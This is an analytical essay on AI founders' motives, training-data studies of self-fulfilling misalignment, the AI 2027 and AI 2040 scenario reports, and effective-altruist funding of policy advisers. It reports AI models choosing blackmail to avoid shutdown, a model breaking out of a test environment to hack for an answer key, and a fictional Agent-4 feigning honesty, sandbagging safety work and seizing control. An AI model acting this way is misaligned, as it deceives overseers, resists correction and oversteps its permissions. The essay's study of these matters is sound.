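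In the critical essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that each company justifies its own acceleration by pointing to competitors who might be less careful, until "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." Companies can keep using this justification indefinitely, since every new laboratory can become the careless rival that worries the next founders. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind. Former OpenAI executives then founded Anthropic, which O'Sullivan describes as presenting itself as the safety-focused alternative while raising billions. Musk now runs his own laboratory, xAI.

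The companies usually reply that the race would go on without them. This is a fair answer to calls for a single laboratory to close, but it does not show that adding another laboratory helps. Brockman offered a more direct defence in 2016, when he told a *Wired* fact-checker that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. On that view, more laboratories are better, provided that none gets far ahead. By July 2017, Sutskever was advising his colleagues to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is hard to reconcile with a balance of power.

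OpenAI's founders also lost confidence in one another. Brockman and Sutskever recalled that Musk had worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. When Musk sought majority control of a proposed for-profit OpenAI in 2017, they had the same fear about him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked whether "political goals" lay behind Altman's wish to be chief executive. The founders had set up the laboratory to keep AGI in safe hands, but within two years they could not agree on who should control it. This gives outsiders reason to doubt any company that says it can be trusted with AGI.

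The trial did not resolve these questions. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims on that basis.

### Ornament and argument

One way to tell whether a founder's reference to fiction matters is to remove it and see whether the reasoning still holds. The reasoning in Musk's testimony does. He uses "Terminator" and "Star Trek" as names for a bad and a good outcome, and "disaster" and "prosperity" would have served as well. His 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" seems to echo Tolkien's ring, but his point about concentrated power also holds without the allusion.

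Altman's blog post sets aside the film version of dangerous AI because he thought a machine indifferent to people was the likelier danger. The Manhattan Project was the comparison that most shaped his proposal. That crash programme began partly from fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first, and Altman's pitch has the same structure, with Google in Germany's place.

Fiction may also influence engineers long before they write about their motives. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that novelists such as Isaac Asimov and William Gibson have inspired several generations of scientists, and that admiration for their work can make some ideas seem established whether or not they are valid. This is plausible, and it would explain why so many people who went into computing saw thinking machines as a natural goal. But the claim is about a whole profession, so it cannot show that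 a particular novel led to a particular company.

### What changed, and what else could explain it

The emails document changes in what the founders set out to build and pay for. In June 2015, when most commercial AI did narrow jobs such as recognising images, Altman defined the mission as creating "the first general AI". He also wanted safety built into the company's design as a "first-class requirement", and that November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

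The third was spending on scale. In November 2015, Musk told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to Google's or Facebook's budgets. He promised to cover whatever others did not give, and later donated at least $38 million. The sociology of expectations predicts this order of events. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent.

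The extinction argument explains the emphasis on safety better than profit or curiosity does, since neither of those requires a board veto over dangerous releases. It explains the spending less well. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, and so run experiments a hundred times bigger in about the same time. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, for about $12 million plus running costs. He reasoned that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed faster hardware, and he compared AI researchers to physicists waiting for a large enough particle accelerator. A laboratory with no fear of extinction could have made the same request. The success of scaling therefore accounts for much of what OpenAI bought, and Sutskever's comparison suggests that scientific ambition mattered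 too.

Critics prefer profit as the explanation. O'Sullivan writes that profit "is really what all this is about". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a more detailed account, in which venture capital sustains the promise of AGI. The promise is so vague and distant that nobody can check it, so it can hold investors' attention for longer than ordinary hype would.

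The early record fits this account poorly. Brockman's pay figures from February 2016 put founding salaries at $275,000 plus some stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. People who wanted only money could have earned more elsewhere. Some of the founders' private forecasts were also specific. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which plainly had not happened by 2020.

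Money mattered more once the founders decided that AGI needed vast amounts of hardware. In September 2017, Musk registered a company as OpenAI's proposed for-profit form, according to OpenAI's own account of the dispute. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that Musk and Altman agreed at the trial that building AI would take enormous sums. The founders may have first sought money to pursue the mission, then let the need for money direct it. *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (Axios, 2026) similarly describes the testimony as showing leaders quickly consumed by power struggles.

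A founder can fear a technology, want to be the one who invents it and hope to get rich at the same time. Emails written to persuade a wealthy donor who already feared AI can be expected to mention that fear. Sacrifices are harder to fake than statements, so the lower salaries and the proposed board veto are better evidence of sincerity than any essay or testimony. Later sections cover the charge that the warnings are a commercial tactic.

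### Whether hostile AI in training text makes models behave worse

Stories might also influence AI through its training data, independently of anyone's motives. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A model trained on many accounts of AI turning on its makers may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then behave this way itself when told that it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned system is one that acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

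*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The team trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most documents that discussed AI or mentioned villains such as HAL 9000 removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well. The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios came from well-known writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but none covered those drawn from textbooks.

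| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These results support the hypothesis, but they give little reason to blame films. Adding synthetic documents about hostile AI raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on scenarios the documents covered and had no effect on the others. Those documents were a mixture of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, but the filter took out news and technical writing as well as stories about AI villains, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from fiction.

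Before releasing a raw model, companies give it further training, known as post-training, to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues post-trained their models, the one trained on documents about hostile AI throughout its initial training made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. But the harm lasted when the team added those documents only near the end of initial training. The benefit of documents about well-behaved AI lasted more reliably. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The team could train each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real tools.

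In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden a difference. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations, the two trained on documents about AI behaviour mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted with some independence, all three had about the same average score. Training on documents about AI misconduct may simply make the issue more familiar to a model, so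 that it learns good behaviour more easily later.

Anthropic came to view stories more favourably while investigating why models sometimes chose blackmail in invented dilemmas to avoid being shut down. A congressman had raised this behaviour at the June 2025 hearing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's safety training had covered conversations but not situations in which the model used tools. When a situation was unfamiliar, the model seemed to treat it as the start of a dramatic story and fall back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests that it was playing a part.

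The researchers inferred the link to science fiction, since they did not remove science fiction from the training data and compare the results. They did find that training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model was not copying an answer. This does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no fiction, brought misconduct across a group of similar tests close to zero.

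Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The company was founded partly out of fear of dangerous AI, and it now uses stories about good AI, written by other AI models, to develop its own. OpenAI got disappointing results and called for research on other versions of the technique.

Two studies from September 2026 raise doubts about whether hostile robots are the main concern in training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories that contained no AI characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Models in the study picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. This suggests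 that a kind but vindictive human adviser in a story could be a worse influence on a chatbot than a hostile robot like the Terminator.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how long such lessons last. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model obeyed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If so few examples can undo the effect of so much text, a laboratory cannot rely on good stories to keep a model well behaved, and whatever a model has absorbed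 from old films may be just as easy to override.

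## Scenario reports: Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and AI 2040

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI researchers, have written about the next few years of AI for officials, investors and journalists, whereas films reach officials more or less by chance. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argues for a government-led project to build AGI. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast in which AI companies automate their own research and people lose control. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), from the same group, describes how governments could avoid that outcome. These reports contain dated predictions and specific proposals, so their influence on policy is easier to look for than a film's.

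### How forecasters build a scenario

*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo directs, explains its method at length. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

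AI 2027 assumes that from 2027 onwards AI speeds up AI research, which bends the trend lines upwards. It expresses this effect as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from growth in computing power. When the multiplier reaches 10 in the story's June 2027, overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast as normal (half of 10 plus half of 1). AI 2027 dates each later milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it, then shortening that time to account for AI's help.

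They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which each player pursues the aims of an assigned role, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The authors wrote one period, asked what would most plausibly follow, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 says its goal is predictive accuracy, but it calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. On AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. In support of its method, AI 2027 cites a scenario that one of its authors wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That scenario got many things wrong, but it anticipated sweeping export controls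 on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

### Testing a policy by narrating it

The group uses the same technique to examine policy proposals and calls this "scenario scrutiny". A policy's advocate writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of a plan to beat China to AGI. An advocate narrating this plan has to explain what the United States does in the year after it wins, while China is catching up. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bargain with China or do nothing, and the slogan about winning doesn't specify which.

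Writing the scenario changed the group's own plans. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had fully automated coding. As they wrote this down, they noticed that the two governments would need equipment to check on each other, and that much of it did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

How effective a policy looks also depends on which story the writer chooses. The group argues that making AI companies liable for damage does little in *AI 2027*, because a company there must either lose the race or risk losing control of its system. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which courts still function and the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful. The group accepts this and says that writing both stories at least shows where people disagree. It also concedes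 that a concrete story can make a writer more confident even if they are still confused about the parts it skips.

Kokotajlo would like officials to go further and hold war games, with a player assigned to break the plan. He told Lawfare that Japanese commanders did this before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In the game, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know the Japanese fleet was coming, and then lost the battle in much the same way.

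### *Situational Awareness* and the call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By his estimate, the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Extending those trends, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that huge numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress on algorithms in a year or less.

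Aschenbrenner based his political argument on that speed. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that AI companies guarded their secrets too poorly to keep them from China. He therefore expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. He also wanted a comfortable lead over China so that the project could slow down and work on safety when it mattered. The essay thus combines the arguments for haste and for caution that came from Good, Vinge and Bostrom.

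Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The top recommendation in the commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a high defence-priority rating for the supplies they needed.

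The timing fits the idea that the essay influenced the Commission. The Commission made its recommendation five months after the essay made the same basic proposal, and people in Washington had discussed the essay widely by then. The recommendation also named AGI as the goal, which was unusual for an official body in 2024.

But the recommendation would have been fairly likely even if Aschenbrenner had never written. The Commission exists to warn about competition with China, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence software company. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison in his 2015 email to Musk, so the Commission need not have taken it from Aschenbrenner. The recommendation also left out the more distinctive parts of his plan, which were protecting the laboratories from foreign spies and using a lead to buy time for safety. Commissioners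 working from the essay would probably have kept some of this. On balance, the recommendation is weak evidence that the essay influenced the Commission. The case for influence would nearly disappear if a draft from before June 2024 already contained the proposal, and would be much stronger if a commissioner had made notes on the essay.

The Commission can only advise, and by the end of 2025 Congress had not created the programme. President Trump used the same comparison in November 2025, when he ordered a "Genesis Mission" and likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. His order directs the Energy Department to use its data and supercomputers for AI-assisted science, not to acquire AGI.

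*Situational Awareness* has had its clearest effect in finance. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm of the same name to bet on the future he described. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The evidence of influence is strong here because the fund would hardly exist without Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the published essay cannot have persuaded the first backers, who included the founders of the payments company Stripe, because he had already announced their support when it came out.

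The fund gives Aschenbrenner a reason to want others to believe him, since its holdings gain value if investors expect more spending on AI. Unlike most essayists, he also loses money if he is badly wrong. The fund's high returns in 2025 show that he was right about demand for chips and electricity, but not that superintelligence is near, since ordinary demand for AI products can also raise chipmakers' share prices.

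### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) to help develop the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By March, Agent-3 can do any coding task better than the best engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year of progress on algorithms every week, and the company's human researchers can barely follow the work.

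The danger comes from OpenBrain's training, which rewards success at difficult tasks but rewards honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore learns to appear honest while caring mainly about its research and about gaining influence. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and doesn't try to escape. OpenBrain's staff become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. A whistleblower leaks their memo about this in October. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

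In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals, and by 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart have arranged a false peace treaty under which a single AI replaces them both. In mid-2030 that AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers and uses the model's past lies to train a lie detector. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power. AI Futures Project wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, and says it is not a recommendation.

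Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Other forecasters copied its format, including in a scenario called *Europe 2031*. These imitations are good evidence that *AI 2027* influenced how people argue about AI. Evidence that it changed what governments do is harder to find, and Vance is the obvious case to examine.

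### What Vance took from it

After Vance brought up the paper in their interview, Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also worried about what chatbots were doing to dating and friendship, and hoped that Pope Leo would offer the moral leadership on AI that he thought the American government could not.

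Vance very likely read at least part of the scenario, since few politicians would volunteer a false claim about a long document to a journalist who had just interviewed its lead author. It is less clear whether the scenario changed his mind. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May he was at least willing to discuss a loss of control, which is weak evidence that the scenario had made an impression on him. But Douthat had asked him directly about a loss of control, and the speech and the interview had very different purposes.

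His answer about China is almost no evidence that *AI 2027* influenced him. A vice president who had never read it would probably have given the same answer, since fear of falling behind China was already the administration's main argument against slowing down. A request to his staff for a plan to deal with uncontrolled AI would be better evidence, if he made it soon after reading the scenario and nothing else had obviously prompted it.

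Vance's reply also illustrates a dispute about what the scenario teaches. AI 2027 is meant as a warning about losing control of AI, and in its race ending it makes no difference which country was ahead. But China appears throughout the story as a thief and a rival, and OpenBrain's leaders use China's progress to justify every risk they take. Readers who already fear China can easily conclude that America must go faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, had made this criticism of the group's work. Ngo thinks the group should reject the idea of a race, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo replied that they had wanted to start from what Washington policymakers already believed, but he conceded that Ngo might be right.

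### *AI 2040*: a recommendation in story form

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is, in its authors' words, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Thomas Larsen led the work. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this story. Instead, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five options:

- Plan D is to race as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while keeping ahead of China.
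- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, by means ranging from strict export controls to sabotage or even missile strikes.
- Plan A is a verified agreement with China to proceed slowly and openly.
- Plan S is to shut advanced AI development down.

The winner in the story chooses Plan A. As Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan starts with control of AI chips. The United States and China oversee the few companies that design and make the chips, and trace those already in use. The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. The governments then move these chips to data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit. Companies must publish how they train new models, but customers' conversations stay private. Publication lets outsiders check for dangerous methods and helps companies in other countries catch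 up, so that no single firm or state has a monopoly.

The collapse of such an agreement would create a new danger, because both countries would have built many more data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. A race that resumed in 2035 could therefore end much faster than one in 2030. To address this, the plan gives each country switches that destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. By the same rule of thumb, a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would work at roughly an eighth of full speed. The authors think it would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

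That deadline is one reason the plan does not simply stop AI. Arms-control agreements also tend to break down, and better hardware will eventually make dangerous systems easy to hide. In the story, both countries raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, then pause when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and monitoring keep these systems contained while the systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles each year, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a dividend supports everyone else. Governments allow superintelligence in 2040.

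"Scenario scrutiny" tests only part of this. Alexander says that other countries in the story behave realistically and try to cheat when cheating benefits them, but that America makes only good choices. The story can therefore show whether China might keep to an agreement, but not whether an American president would propose one. One commenter on the launch post doubted that politicians would share the authors' view of superintelligence by 2028. He thought a president would be more likely to nationalise AI companies if they became as unpopular as they do in the scenario. That is a serious gap, since a government that owned the leading laboratory might be less willing to publish its research.

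*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other but contains no decision procedures. Other critics think the plan is too permissive. A commenter on the LessWrong launch post argued that publishing research could help someone find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would not catch. An *AI 2040* author replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would also have downsides, and that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040* wondered who such scenarios are for, since politicians would find much of the material too strange to be persuasive.

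Within a month, Kokotajlo had second thoughts about the order of events in the story, where almost nothing important happens until the agreement with China. He told Lawfare that he would now put serious American regulation first, because it would be easier to pass and would make an agreement more likely. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he added that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

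He had also raised his estimate of the chance that governments adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate for the unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. He did so after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Around 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. The petition followed both *AI 2040* and the break-out, and the break-out alone could explain it, so the petition isn't clear evidence of the scenario's influence. The same is true of the federal AI bills of 2026.

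### Whether vivid detail misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more probable if they can easily imagine them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own writing may have this effect on its authors.

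One reply is that the steps in *AI 2027* are not independent, because if AI learns to do research, several later steps become more likely. Suppose the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other nine has a 95% chance if all the steps before it have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of about 50%. These figures are as invented as the first set, but the gap between 11% and 50% shows how much the result depends on a judgement about how strongly the steps are linked, which the story does not make explicit.

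The second reply is stronger. A person can worry about losing control of AI without believing that spies will steal a particular model in February 2027, because many different sequences of events could lead to loss of control, and their probabilities add up. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing, whatever route events take. This is a good defence of his conclusion, but the case for it then has to come from general arguments about training and oversight. The details about spies and committees can show what such a future might look like, but they don't make it more probable.

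The objection is more damaging to *AI 2040*, because a disaster can happen in many ways while a plan fails if any essential step fails. The chips have to be found, the inspections have to work, and two rival governments have to keep to the agreement for a decade. *AI 2040* seems to recognise this, and puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between about 4% and 17%. Kokotajlo defends the plan as the least bad option he knows of.

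### How assumptions set the dates

The dates in these reports depend heavily on choices that most readers never see. METR's trend is a simple example. Suppose AI can complete coding tasks that take a person one hour, and that replacing a company's programmers requires completing tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year's work. The length of task AI can complete would then have to double eleven times.

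| Assumed pace of doubling | Time to reach 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Every seven months | 77 months |
| Every four months | 44 months |
| Four months at first, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 27 months |

Each row has the same starting point and goal, but the time needed to reach the goal ranges from over six years to just over two. Under the last assumption, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so any target, however demanding, would be reached within that time.

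FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete for coding to count as fully automated, or whether any finite length would be enough. They add that disagreement over whether task length will keep doubling faster can lead to "vastly different predictions".

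The forecasters have responded by adding other methods. One estimates how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies and extends that trend, and another uses the companies' revenue. Agreement between the methods would be reassuring, although the same few people choose the assumptions for all of them. The group also publishes its models, so critics can change an assumption and see how the predicted date changes, which most political forecasts don't allow.

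### The record and the revisions

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and the result depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of groups of related ones already gave 75% in February. Still, the scenario was right about the direction of events, and progress was a quarter to a third slower than it predicted, which is a better result than one would expect of fiction.

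The dates have moved a good deal since publication. The forecasts below concern slightly different milestones, so only the broad direction is comparable.

| When | Revision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028, though he and his co-authors think 2027 the most likely single year |
| July 2025 | Changes to the model push the median for a superhuman coder back by 1.5 years |
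| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI reaches 2030 |
| April 2026 | His median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The group expects AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The title of AI 2027, published in April 2025, could mislead readers without being wrong. It gave the year the authors thought most likely for the arrival of AGI, which comes earlier than the median when a forecast allows for long delays. They later added a note to the scenario's website to correct the impression that they had been certain of 2027. They also fixed a graph of AI progress after finding a mistake in how they had produced one of its curves.

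Critics can fairly say that a forecast that moves from 2028 to 2030 and back within about a year gives policymakers little information. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project replies that it had promised to revise in both directions. That is a reasonable defence, because a forecaster whose revisions always go the same way is ignoring something predictable. But swings this large mean officials should prefer policies that make sense across a range of dates.

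The November revision was the sharpest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues did, had given only even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. The group now puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

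This conclusion rests largely on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold at the low end and about 2.5-fold at the high end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that other prominent forecasters also revised their views after METR's report, including Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Because they were reacting to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical, and those who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect institutions to adapt to it much more slowly than any of these scenarios assume.

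## Who paid for the advisers: funding and personnel in Washington

Since 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on training and employing people who might think scenario reports are worth reading. Such a report can influence an official only if someone in the office thinks so. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is probably the best-known funder linked to effective altruism, and reducing the dangers of advanced AI is one of its main causes.

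The foundation usually makes a grant to a think tank, university centre or fellowship programme, which finds people who understand AI and teaches them how government works. The recipient then places them in a congressional office or federal agency, often while still paying them, or has them write research for officials. Some of them later take permanent government jobs. The money can also pass through more than one organisation. According to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from another think tank, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.

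Federal agencies often take on these advisers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows a university or nonprofit to lend an employee to an agency for a limited time and keep paying the salary. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained about the lack of reporting in a letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), and wrote that the foundation alone had requested money to help support 1,630 such positions. Most loans under the act have nothing to do with worries about extinction.

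### Horizon's fellows in Congress

On 13 October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technologists in government. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had helped draw up a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies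 now.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how the programme works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. Horizon pays most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, for one or two years. It hopes that fellows will stay in government after its funding ends, and Zwetsloot said that higher pay would attract people who would not later accept a government salary.

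Open Philanthropy set up the programme and paid almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

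Zwetsloot replied that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said that fellows and their hosts choose the work, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, also said the two organisations were separate. But The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reproduces his further remark that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil", before they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows. Horizon's claim of independence is therefore weaker for its first class of fellows than for later ones.

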